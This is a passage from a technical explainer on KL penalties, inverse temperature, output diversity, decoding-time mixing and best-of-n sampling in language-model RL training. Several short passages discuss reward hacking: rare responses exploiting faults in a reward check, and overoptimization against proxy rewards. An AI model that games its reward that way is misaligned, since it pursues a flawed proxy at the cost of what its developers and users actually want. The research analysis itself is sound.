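| Reversed penalty, $\beta=0.1$ | 4.5% | 0.9% | 94.6% |

The difference is much larger for rare responses. Suppose again that one response in a million earns one extra point. Raising its probability to $p$ gives a reversed divergence of about $-\ln(1-p)$, however rare the response was. For $\beta$ below 1, the objective $p+\beta\ln(1-p)$ is largest at $p=1-\beta$. At $\beta=0.2$ the response has a probability of 80%, compared with 0.015% under the Boltzmann policy. The reversed penalty does little to stop training from making a rare response common, because it mainly penalizes lowering the probability of responses the reference model often gives.

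Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular RL algorithm, uses $K_3$ as its penalty. It samples several responses to a prompt and scores each relative to the others. GRPO's usual implementation differentiates $K_3$ token by token, so the calculation for a single choice doesn't carry over exactly. Tang and Munos show that the token-level version doesn't follow the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. Training also has to sample a rare response before it can reinforce it. Still, GRPO's penalty may restrain rare exploits less strongly than the Boltzmann formula implies.

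Even when the gradient at each token is correct, token-level losses also omit an early token's effect on which tokens follow, and therefore on the size of later penalties. If a model begins its answer with an unusual word that leads to a passage where it differs greatly from the reference model, the penalty on that passage doesn't make the model less likely to choose the word.

Subtracting $K_1$ from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, avoids these errors. The RL algorithm then adjusts the probability of each response according to its total penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested four arrangements of the KL penalty and several values of $\beta$ by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematical problems.

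| Estimator | Where it enters | Correct gradient on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| $K_1$ | Loss | No | Unstable |
| $K_3$ | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| $K_3$ | Loss, as in GRPO | No | Stable |

Of the two stable arrangements, $K_1$ in the reward gave better models. With Qwen at $\beta=0.05$, accuracy was higher by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. The stated objective was the same in every case, so a published value of $\beta$ means little without knowing which estimator was used and where it was applied.

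$K_2$ has the opposite problem to $K_3$. Its average is wrong, but its gradient is right for a single choice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) therefore combines the value of $K_3$ with the gradient of $K_2$. This correction works only if the samples come from the current model. In large training runs, one group of computers often generates responses with a slightly older copy of the model while another group updates the weights. None of Shah and colleagues' four arrangements has a correct gradient in that case.

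Developers sometimes clip the log ratio of a response to keep extreme samples from destabilizing training, which also changes the trade-off. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that clipping reduces sampling noise but leaves an error that more data can't remove. Suppose a response has a prior probability of one in a trillion and a lead of two points. At $\beta=0.1$, the Boltzmann policy gives it 0.05% of the time. If the log ratio is capped at 10, the penalty on any response is at most one point, and the best policy gives this response almost every time.

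The original version of GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. With a pass/fail reward, the difference in reward between a correct answer and a wrong one becomes about 2 if half the answers are correct and about 10 if 1% are. The same $\beta$ is therefore a much weaker penalty on hard prompts than on moderately difficult ones.

### Recipes with and without a penalty

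The penalty is still common in RLHF, but many developers have dropped it when training with verifiable rewards. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two open recipes for reasoning models from 2025, both omit it. Lambert lists several recent examples in *Lecture 10*. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. Open-instruct, a public training library, keeps a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05. TRL, another widely used library, has deleted its adaptive controller for $\beta$.

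Lambert helped develop TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The team found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose $\beta=0$. Their main problem was a mismatch between the model that generated the responses and the model in training, and it worsened in conversations of more than ten turns. Newer methods therefore ignore tokens on which these two models differ too much. This limits the size of each update, but many small updates can still take a model far from its starting point.

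Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty can help with the same kind of mismatch. They trained a small Qwen model on an arithmetic puzzle, using samples from much older copies of itself. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a penalty with $\beta=0.005$ stabilized it when the estimator was $K_1$ in the reward or $K_3$ in the loss. The reward was an exact check, so the penalty helped by steadying optimization, not by guarding against errors in the reward or reflecting a limit on the model's computation.

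A KL-penalized recipe may also change its reference model during training. Lambert notes in *Regularization* that the reference can be a checkpoint from earlier in the RL run. The penalty then limits movement from that checkpoint, but the total distance from the original model can keep growing, as it did over the eight rounds of Song and Zhu's planning experiment.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have disclosed whether they use a KL penalty to train their current models, or what coefficients they use. OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT are from 2022. To interpret a coefficient, outsiders would also need to know the reward scale, the estimator, the reference model and the typical response length.

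### Infinite alpha and finite training

With $\beta=0$, the inverse temperature in the objective is infinite, and the best policy gives only responses with the highest reward. If training stops early, the model can be much closer to its prior. Suppose each update multiplies the weight of every option by $e^{\eta U(x)}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities. After $n$ updates the policy is proportional to $Q(x)\,e^{n\eta U(x)}$, which is the Boltzmann policy at $\alpha=n\eta$. With $\eta=0.01$, 300 updates produce the policy for $\alpha=3$, although the objective contains no penalty. Real gradient steps don't follow this path exactly, but they also change the model gradually, so stopping early can partly replace a penalty.

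An infinite $\alpha$ does not always imply a large divergence either. A model that answers a question correctly 5% of the time can become always correct with a KL divergence of only 3.0 nats from its starting policy, if it keeps its correct answers in their original proportions. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, under idealized conditions, RL with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy, among those the network can represent.

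The proof models training as repeatedly discarding the model's incorrect samples and refitting the model to the rest. Ordinary gradient steps may behave differently. If a network could set the score of each answer independently, a gradient step would raise the scores of correct answers in proportion to their current probabilities. Common correct answers would then become even more likely relative to rare ones, and the final policy would be further from the prior than necessary.

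Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments nevertheless support the general idea. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. They trained some copies with RL, using a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty, and others with supervised fine-tuning (imitating supplied answers). At similar performance on the new task, the RL models kept much more of their earlier abilities and had moved less in KL divergence from the original model.

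The researchers compared four training methods on the science questions to find the cause. Two methods used samples from the model being trained, and two used fixed data from elsewhere. In each pair, one method learned from incorrect answers as well as correct ones. Both methods that used the model's own samples kept it closer to where it started, whether or not they learned from incorrect answers. Fixed data can instead pull a model towards responses it would almost never give.

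Other runs without a penalty did move far from the reference policy. In the 2023 experiments with PPO, removing KL control raised the reward but also greatly increased the divergence. In a run of OLMo-2-7B that Lambert shows, with a verifiable reward and $\beta=0$, the divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing over about a million responses. The type of reward probably matters, because the reward from a check cannot rise further once the model passes every time, while a learned reward can often keep rising as the responses become stranger.

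### Beta, training length or measured KL

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested which measure of change best predicts how much a model forgets, using a small image-classification network that they could train to convergence. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, the direction that RLHF penalizes, explained 93%. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ explained 71% of the variation. The language models were of moderate size, so the relation may not hold for the largest ones.

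The researchers also used the classifier to test whether forgetting depended on the divergence or the training method. They calculated the labels that would make the network perfectly accurate with the least divergence, then trained it on those labels by supervised fine-tuning. This network forgot less than the one trained by RL, so measured divergence helped explain forgetting in a way that the choice of algorithm did not.

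Training length is useful for comparing checkpoints from one run, but how far the model moves in a thousand updates depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the reward. $\beta$ is even less informative. It has no effect when developers differentiate $K_1$, it changes throughout training under an adaptive controller, and it is zero for every model trained without a penalty, no matter how far the model has moved.

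Measured KL is the best of the three because it depends only on the two models and the prompts. Wang and colleagues track it to see how far their policy has drifted, although their objective has no KL penalty. Developers who report it need to state the direction, the prompts, and whether the figure is per token or per response. Even then, the probability of a rare response can increase greatly while the average KL stays small.

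The divergence also doesn't measure how strongly the reward influenced the movement, since a model can drift for reasons unrelated to reward. Estimating an effective $\alpha$ requires comparing the log ratios of individual responses with their rewards, as Song and Zhu did in their planning experiment.

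## How the penalty affects the diversity of outputs

The Boltzmann policy is random at every finite inverse temperature, yet models trained with a KL penalty often repeat themselves. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, had a model trained with DPO write two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The doctor frequently had the same name and the same relationship to the patient. The formula allows this, because a policy that gives an alternative a one-in-a-million chance is still random, even though hardly any user will ever see that alternative.

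### Two terms in one penalty

The KL divergence is the difference between two quantities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=H(P,Q)-H(P),\qquad H(P,Q)=-\sum_x P(x)\ln Q(x),\qquad H(P)=-\sum_x P(x)\ln P(x).$$

The KL divergence can be written as $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = H(P,Q) - H(P)$, where $H(P)$ is the entropy, or spread, of the policy $P$, and $H(P,Q)$ is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy gives responses that are improbable under the reference model $Q$. Subtracting $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ from the reward therefore adds $\beta H(P)$, which rewards variety, and subtracts $\beta H(P,Q)$, which penalizes unusual text.

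In the two-reply model with an even prior, the cross-entropy is $\ln 2=0.693$ for every policy, so the penalty only rewards variety. Moving the policy to a 90–10 split lowers its entropy from 0.693 to 0.325, and this drop accounts for the whole divergence of 0.368.

With an uneven prior, the cross-entropy term alone would make the policy narrower, because it is lowest when the policy always gives the reference model's most likely response. In the example with poor, decent and excellent responses, always giving the poor one has a cross-entropy of 0.11, compared with 0.36 for the reference model. Without a reward, only the entropy bonus keeps the policy from always giving that response.

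The coefficient $\beta$ scales both the penalty for moving away from the reference text and the bonus for variety, so developers who lower it to weaken the penalty also shrink the bonus.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same split to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model's output concentrates on one or a few kinds of response. Its proof correctly shows that the optimal policy gives some probability to every response the reference model can produce, but the proof sets no useful lower limit on that probability.

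### When 80% of people prefer one answer

Suppose that 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that reproduces this preference is $\ln(0.8/0.2)=\ln 4$, or 1.39 points. If A and B are equally likely under the prior, the optimal policy has odds of

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=e^{\ln 4/\beta}=4^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta=1$ the odds are 4 to 1, so the model gives A 80% of the time, in line with the population. At $\beta=0.1$ the odds are $4^{10}$, or about a million, to 1. Slocum and colleagues, who use the same example, put typical coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01 the odds are about $10^{60}$ to 1.

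The reward model and the optimization in this example are both perfectly accurate. If a developer saw only answer A, that would be the correct result of optimizing the objective, though the developer might suspect a bug or too little exploration.

Whether this is bad depends on why people disagree. If the question is how to reduce income inequality, a model that always gives the majority's answer misrepresents public opinion. If the question is factual and 20% of the labelers made a mistake, few users would want the wrong answer 20% of the time. A low $\beta$ then acts like a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues note that labelers disagreed on 37% of comparisons in their main dataset, and that much of this disagreement may be noise.

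Narrow outputs can also hurt performance when a model gets several attempts. In one example, 60% of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use one technique and 40% use another, but only the second works. With an even prior and $\beta=0.1$, the odds in favour of the first technique are $1.5^{10}$, or 58 to 1. The model then has a 16% chance of using the second technique at least once in ten attempts. If it used that technique 40% of the time, the chance would be 99%.

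### Separate weights for variety and familiarity

Slocum and colleagues propose to give the two terms their own coefficients. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximizes

$$\sum_x P(x)U(x)+\tau H(P)-\beta H(P,Q),$$

where $\tau$ is the weight on entropy. (They call it $\alpha$, which here is the inverse temperature.) The best policy is

$$P(x)\ \propto\ Q(x)^{\beta/\tau}\,e^{U(x)/\tau}.$$

Setting $\tau=\beta$ recovers the Boltzmann policy. A larger $\tau$ flattens that policy by raising each whole response's probability to the power $\beta/\tau$ and rescaling. To see what the extra coefficient adds, suppose the reference model favours B by 90% to 10% while people still prefer A by 80% to 20%.

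| Entropy weight $\tau$ | Cross-entropy weight $\beta$ | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.999% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 76% |
| 1 | 0 | 80% |

With a single coefficient, the policy stays close either to the reference model's preference or to unanimity. An intermediate value of $\beta$ does give 80% in this case, but that value depends on the prior for each question. With $\tau=1$ and a small $\beta$, the policy comes near 80% for any prior that isn't extremely lopsided.

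The experiments tested Soft Preference Learning on Mistral-7B models, using a version that, like DPO, learns directly from comparisons. The chat experiments used $\beta=0.1$ in training and varied $\tau$ from 0.1 to 1.1. The evaluation drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and measured diversity by the distance between numerical representations of the texts, logical disagreement, and variety of content. Another language model judged the last two. The evaluation also used three measures of quality, including the win rate on a chatbot benchmark. DPO with a raised sampling temperature, the decoding setting that flattens each next-token distribution, gave a worse trade-off than Soft Preference Learning on all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. Stronger decoding methods matched or beat Soft Preference Learning on three of the nine.

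On mathematics, a problem counted as solved if any of 128 sampled solutions was correct. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hard problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school exercises, Soft Preference Learning did 10% better than DPO at 128 samples and needed only 84 samples to match DPO's result. Models trained with Soft Preference Learning were also better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that their probabilities were closer to how often they were right.

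The best results came from values of $\tau$ between $\beta$ and 1. Full proportional representation, at $\tau=1$, reduced quality too much, possibly because some of the disagreement in the data was noise.

### Matching people's preferences exactly

The last row of the table, with no cross-entropy term, is close to an earlier proposal by Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024). In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, they asked which penalty would make a model's response probabilities match the preferences in the reward model, so that each response has a probability proportional to $e^{U(x)}$. They assumed that the penalty depends on the policy's probability for a response, and derived a differential equation for it. Apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, the only solution is $-\ln P(x)$ with a weight of exactly 1, and its average is the entropy.

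With a KL penalty, the optimal policy doesn't generally match people's preferences, because it also reflects the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model produces B 99 times as often as A, and people prefer A to B by 4 to 1, the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ produces A only about 4% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which a minority's preference has almost no effect on the model's outputs.

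Researchers generated pairs of responses and found that the reference model often favoured one almost completely, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a response's probability is a product over its tokens. If so, some of the imbalance reflects wording rather than opinion. Two replies that recommend the same dish can differ in probability by a factor of millions because one is longer.

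The entropy penalty alone failed badly on real text. With it, OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, produced text that no longer read like human writing. Its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Perplexity is high when a model assigns low probabilities to the tokens it generates. The penalty failed because nonsensical sequences far outnumber sensible ones. OPT, like GPT-2, can produce about $10^{113}$ sequences of 24 tokens. Even if $10^{30}$ of them were sensible, they would need rewards about 190 points higher than the nonsense to make up half of the policy's output. A reward model trained on comparisons between sensible texts is unlikely to provide such a gap.

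Xiao and colleagues therefore used the entropy penalty only for responses whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and kept a KL penalty for the rest. They measured the mismatch as the divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's on pairs of responses. Compared with KL-penalized training, their method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But the new models usually had lower entropy. For OPT at one setting, it was between 1.51 and 1.71, compared with 1.85 under the KL penalty. A model can therefore match people's preferences better on such pairs without giving more varied output.

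### Whether the objective is designed to collapse

A popular explanation for narrow outputs is the direction of the divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, calls $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ "mode-seeking" and proposes approximating the opposite direction instead. The idea comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. If the simple distribution is a single bell curve and the target has two peaks, minimizing the divergence in one direction puts the curve on one peak, and minimizing it in the other stretches the curve over both.

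GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, object that this reasoning applies only when the fitted distribution can't represent both peaks. If the model is sufficiently flexible, minimizing the divergence in either direction leads to the target, so diversity depends on whether the target itself has several peaks. They call a target diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability, and show that common settings prevent this. With $\beta=0.001$, a reward difference of 0.1 between two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy produces odds of about $10^{43}$ to one. If two correct answers have equal rewards but one starts out much rarer, it stays much rarer at every $\beta$, in both directions of the divergence.

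In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. At several values of $\beta$, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favoured.

The target distribution can't explain all of this collapse. With equal rewards, no value of $\beta$ would make the less likely number the only answer, so training must have caused the collapse in the runs that didn't settle on 1. Each update reinforces whichever number the model happened to sample, so a number sampled more often by chance can become even more likely. The paper's algebra shows that the objective often has a narrow optimum, but in its simplest experiment the outputs collapsed further than the objective requires.

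*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to the reward term. It argues that maximizing expected reward concentrates the policy on a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. The 80–20 example favours the first explanation, since without the penalty the model would give answer A every time. Criticism of the penalty is better directed at its single coefficient and at the uneven prior it preserves.

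GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy changes the rewards. They pick a threshold $t$ and take as an anchor $z$ the response above it that is likeliest under the reference model. Every response with a reward of at least $t$ then gets the new reward

$$U(z)+\beta\ln\frac{Q(z)}{Q(x)}.$$

The bonus for rarity exactly offsets the prior, so all good responses become equally likely. With a threshold of 1 and $\alpha=3$, the model with three responses would give the poor one 20% of the time and each of the other two 40%. Its average reward would be 1.20 instead of 1.46, because the method no longer distinguishes decent responses from excellent ones.

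In the task with two numbers, many runs with this change learned to give both about equally often. The evidence from open-ended chat is weaker. With the usual KL direction, the average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.88 to 4.14, an increase smaller than its standard error. The method would also make a rare response that exploits a fault in the check as likely as an ordinary correct one, a risk the researchers don't discuss.

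### Random outputs from an overoptimized model

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, found that an entropy bonus doesn't protect against overoptimization, the fall in true utility when a policy is pushed further towards a proxy reward. This suggests that entropy doesn't measure how gently a model has been optimized. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, with an entropy bonus scaled by response length and no reference model in the objective. GPT-4o-mini then compared the summaries with reference summaries.

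At the learning rate that works well with a KL penalty, the model with 1 billion parameters overoptimized whatever the size of the bonus. At a tenth of that rate, the runs that didn't overoptimize won 50–55% of comparisons, up from 30–35% before RL, but a run with no bonus also won about 50%. With 2.8 billion parameters, no run with the bonus beat the starting model, even at a twentieth of the usual learning rate, while a KL-penalized run at the full rate did well.

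Entropy fell and then stabilized in the good runs, but rose in the overoptimized ones. This fits Xiao and colleagues' result, since most changes that make a language model more random also make its text less sensible. Measured KL wasn't a reliable warning of overoptimization, because the smaller and larger models ended at almost the same divergence from their reference models, but only the larger one overoptimized.

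The randomness of a policy's outputs does not reliably indicate how strongly it was optimized, even for exact Boltzmann policies. Suppose three models each answer A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so each has an entropy of 0.50 nats.

- One started that way and has had no further training, so its inverse temperature is 0.
- Another started from an even split and learned from the 80–20 preference at $\alpha=1$. It has moved 0.19 nats.
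- The last one started with A at 8%, B at 2% and wrong answers at 90%. Training rewarded A and B equally, and it has reached the limit of infinite $\alpha$, 2.3 nats from its prior.

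## Changing the effective inverse temperature after training

Without retraining a language model, people can make it more or less selective by lowering its sampling temperature, mixing it with its reference model, keeping the best of several responses, or sampling from a power of its distribution. Of these methods, only mixing with the reference model changes the inverse temperature in the theory's sense, which means replacing $Q(x)e^{\alpha U(x)}$ by $Q(x)e^{\alpha' U(x)}$ with the same prior and reward.

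### Sampling temperature

A language model with sampling temperature $T$ raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. At $T=1$ nothing changes, and as $T$ approaches zero the model always picks the likeliest token. The name suggests that $1/T$ is the inverse temperature of the theory. To see the difference, suppose first that the model could rescale the probabilities of whole responses:

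$$P_T(x)\ \propto\ P(x)^{1/T}\ \propto\ Q(x)^{1/T}\,e^{\alpha U(x)/T}.$$

Halving $T$ doubles $\alpha$, but it also squares the prior. It is therefore equivalent to doubling $\alpha$ alone only if all the options are equally likely under the prior. For the poor, decent and excellent responses, starting from the policy at $\alpha=1$, halving $T$ and doubling $\alpha$ alone have opposite effects.

| Policy | Poor | Decent | Excellent | Expected reward |
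|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=1$, $T=1$ | 74% | 20% | 6% | 0.32 |
| $\alpha=1$, $T=0.5$ | 93% | 7% | 0.6% | 0.08 |
| $\alpha=1$, $T=2$ | 55% | 29% | 16% | 0.61 |
| $\alpha=2$, $T=1$ | 43% | 32% | 26% | 0.83 |

As $T$ approaches zero, the model always gives the poor response, because that is still the most likely. Its reward is then 0, below the untrained model's 0.11. Raising $T$ to 2 nearly doubles the reward, because it flattens a prior that strongly favours the poor response. If training had gone further, to $\alpha=3$, the excellent response would be the most likely and a low sampling temperature would help.

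Equally good answers keep their prior proportions at every $\alpha$, but $T=0.5$ turns a ratio of nine to one into 81 to one.

### Sharpening tokens or whole responses

In practice, decoders apply $T$ one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that this differs from applying it to whole responses. A variant of their example shows why. Suppose a model begins its reply with "Yes" 40% of the time and always finishes that reply the same way. Otherwise it begins with "No" and picks one of three continuations with equal probability, so each of those replies has a probability of 20%.

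Raising the probabilities of whole replies to the fourth power and rescaling gives the "Yes" reply a probability of 84%. A decoder at $T=1/4$ instead does this to the probabilities of the first words, 0.4 and 0.6, so it gives the "Yes" reply only 16% of the time, less often than each of the others. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the "Yes" reply also approaches zero, even though it was originally twice as likely as any other reply.

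Token-by-token decoding sums the probabilities of all the continuations and then raises the sum to a power, whereas sharpening whole responses raises each probability to the power before summing. Sharpening whole responses therefore favours an opening with one very probable continuation over an opening with many moderately probable ones. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where a plausible early step can leave no good way to continue.

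Slocum and colleagues point out that whole-response temperature preserves the ranking of responses by probability, while token-level temperature can change it. Token-level temperatures above 1 also quickly produce gibberish. If one suitable token has a probability of 99.9% and 50,000 unsuitable ones share the rest equally, then at $T=1.4$ the unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 14%. At this temperature, stories from Slocum and colleagues' DPO model contained many non-words. Soft Preference Learning, which flattens the distribution over whole responses, degraded much less at a whole-response temperature of 2.

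### Mixing the tuned model with its reference

A better way to change $\alpha$ combines the two models' probabilities with a weight $\lambda$:

$$P_\lambda(x)\ \propto\ Q(x)^{1-\lambda}\,P(x)^{\lambda}\ \propto\ Q(x)\,e^{\lambda\alpha U(x)}.$$

The exponents of $Q$ sum to one, so the prior is unchanged and $\alpha$ becomes $\lambda\alpha$. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the reference model, and $\lambda=1$ gives the tuned model. Values above 1 extrapolate to a higher inverse temperature than the one used in training. With $\lambda=3$, the three-response policy at $\alpha=1$ becomes exactly the policy at $\alpha=3$, which gives the excellent response 60% of the time.

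Mixing the two models doesn't require knowing the reward or its scale, because their log ratio already contains the scaled reward. This means $\lambda$ multiplies the tuned model's implicit reward. If training stopped early or taught the model an accidental habit, the implicit reward reflects that, and mixing amplifies it.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) turned this identity into a decoding method. At each step, the method runs both models and adds $\lambda$ times the tuned model's logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities, to $1-\lambda$ times the reference model's. This is only an approximation of the mixture over whole responses, for the same reason that token-level temperature is.

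For example, suppose the reference model chooses equally between two openings. One always leads to a reward of 1, and the other leads to a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability. After training at $\alpha=1$, the model picks the uncertain opening 61% of the time. At $\alpha=3$, this should rise to 91%, because the model is then more likely to reach the reward of 2 after that opening. Token-level mixing with $\lambda=3$ gives only 79%. For $\lambda$ above 1, token-level mixing gives too little weight to openings whose outcomes vary widely.

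Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by retraining. They trained a summarization model at $\beta=0.1$, then used values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10 to imitate coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01. They also trained a separate model at each of these coefficients. PaLM 2, a larger language model, compared the summaries on 1,000 test posts. The mixed and retrained models performed similarly, even for $\lambda$ above 1, and in both cases a $\beta$ below 0.1 gave better summaries. In a simpler task, which rewarded summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, the mixed and retrained models also produced summaries of similar length.

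Large values of $\lambda$ worked less well in other examples. The researchers asked mixtures of the Zephyr-7B chat model and its reference model how to make a fake credit card. The reference model alone gave instructions, and the chat model alone refused. At $\lambda=10$ the mixture also refused, but its text was partly garbled. In another task, a model had to rewrite lists of arguments as prose. At $\lambda=0.011$ it invented content, at 2 it did well, and at 5 it copied the arguments word for word and added stray text.

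These examples don't show whether a model retrained with the same small $\beta$ would have failed in the same way. Errors in the log ratio could also have caused the failures. If the log ratio for a token is 0.5 nats too high, the error multiplies the token's odds by 1.6 at $\lambda=1$ and by 148 at $\lambda=10$.

Running two models doubles decoding time and memory. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using the mixture to find a promising $\beta$ and then retraining at that value. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to reproduce the mixed next-token distribution, and can repeat the process starting from that model.

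### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws $n$ responses from a model, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the resulting policy for the case where no two responses have the same reward. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that one draw scores no higher than $x$, and $F^-(x)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then

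$$P_n(x)=F(x)^n-F^-(x)^n,$$

because $x$ wins if no draw beats it and at least one draw is $x$ itself.

For the three responses, $F$ is 0.90, 0.99 and 1. We can compare best-of-10 with the Boltzmann policy that has the same KL divergence from the prior.

| Policy | Poor | Decent | Excellent | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 35% | 56% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 9.6 |
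| Boltzmann, $\alpha=1.98$ | 43% | 31% | 25% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 25 |

The Boltzmann policy has a higher expected reward, as it must at equal divergence, because it makes the rare excellent response 25 times as likely. Best-of-n can make a response at most $n$ times as likely, because a response must be among the $n$ draws to be selected, and the chance of that is at most $nQ(x)$. Expected harm therefore grows at most $n$-fold, the same guarantee that a quantilizer with $q=1/n$ gives.

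The KL divergence has a limit too:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_n\,\|\,Q)\ \le\ \ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This comes to 1.4 nats for 10 draws, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treated it as exact. It is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to draw the same response twice, as with most long texts. For a question with a short, obvious answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", it is too high even at about 20 draws. In the three-response example, the true divergence can't exceed 4.6 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

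Rescaling the rewards changes nothing, because best-of-n uses only their order. A developer can therefore interpret $n=10$ without knowing the reward scale, which isn't possible for $\beta=0.1$. We can make the connection with inverse temperature exact when there are so many responses that each has a tiny probability. Let $u(x)$ be the fraction of draws that $x$ beats. The policy is then

$$P_n(x)=n\,Q(x)\,u(x)^{n-1}=n\,Q(x)\,e^{(n-1)\ln u(x)}.$$

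This is a Boltzmann policy with inverse temperature $n-1$ and utility $\ln u(x)$, the logarithm of the response's percentile. Drawing more responses therefore raises the inverse temperature, but for a utility that ignores how much better one response is than another. This utility is nearly flat at the top. With $n=10$, the policy favours a response at the 99.99th percentile over one at the 99th by only 9%, however much higher its reward is.

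If rewards follow a normal distribution, best-of-n comes close to the Boltzmann policy in reward as well. The best of 10 draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.67 for the Boltzmann policy at the same divergence, and for 1,000 draws the figures are 3.24 and 3.44. Matching a higher $\alpha$ soon requires a large number of draws. When the standard deviation is one unit of reward, 1,000 draws correspond to only about $\alpha=3.4$.

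These gains add to those from training. If reward is normally distributed under the reference model, a model trained to $\alpha=2$ has an average reward two standard deviations above the reference model's, and taking the best of 10 samples from it adds another 1.54.

Beirami and colleagues also compare best-of-n with drawing responses until one passes a threshold, which is how a satisficer searches. If a tenth of responses pass, this takes 10 draws on average, and the result beats a response from the reference model 95% of the time. Best-of-10 does so at most 91% of the time, but it stays closer to the reference model, with a divergence of 1.4 nats instead of 2.3. The threshold method therefore wins more often than best-of-n for the same average number of draws, but less often for the same divergence.

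### How many responses to draw

The right $n$ depends on how accurate the reward model is. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for rewards with a known upper limit. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on responses from the prior. Since best-of-n makes no response more than $n$ times as likely, the average squared error on the responses it selects is at most $n\varepsilon^2$. The average error is therefore at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, this bound is 0.1 for one draw and 1.0 for 100 draws.

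More draws also make it more likely that at least one response is good. How quickly that probability rises depends on the coverage coefficient $C$, the average density ratio of the good policy that best-of-n is meant to match. Balancing the two effects gives a best $n$ of roughly $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$ for rewards between 0 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. With $C=10$, this is about 22 draws for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 100 for $\varepsilon=0.01$.

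In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) choose $n$ from data. Their HedgeTune algorithm takes responses with both proxy rewards and true utilities, and finds the $n$ beyond which drawing more responses no longer raises the average true utility. The true utilities might come from a stronger model that is too expensive to use on every response.

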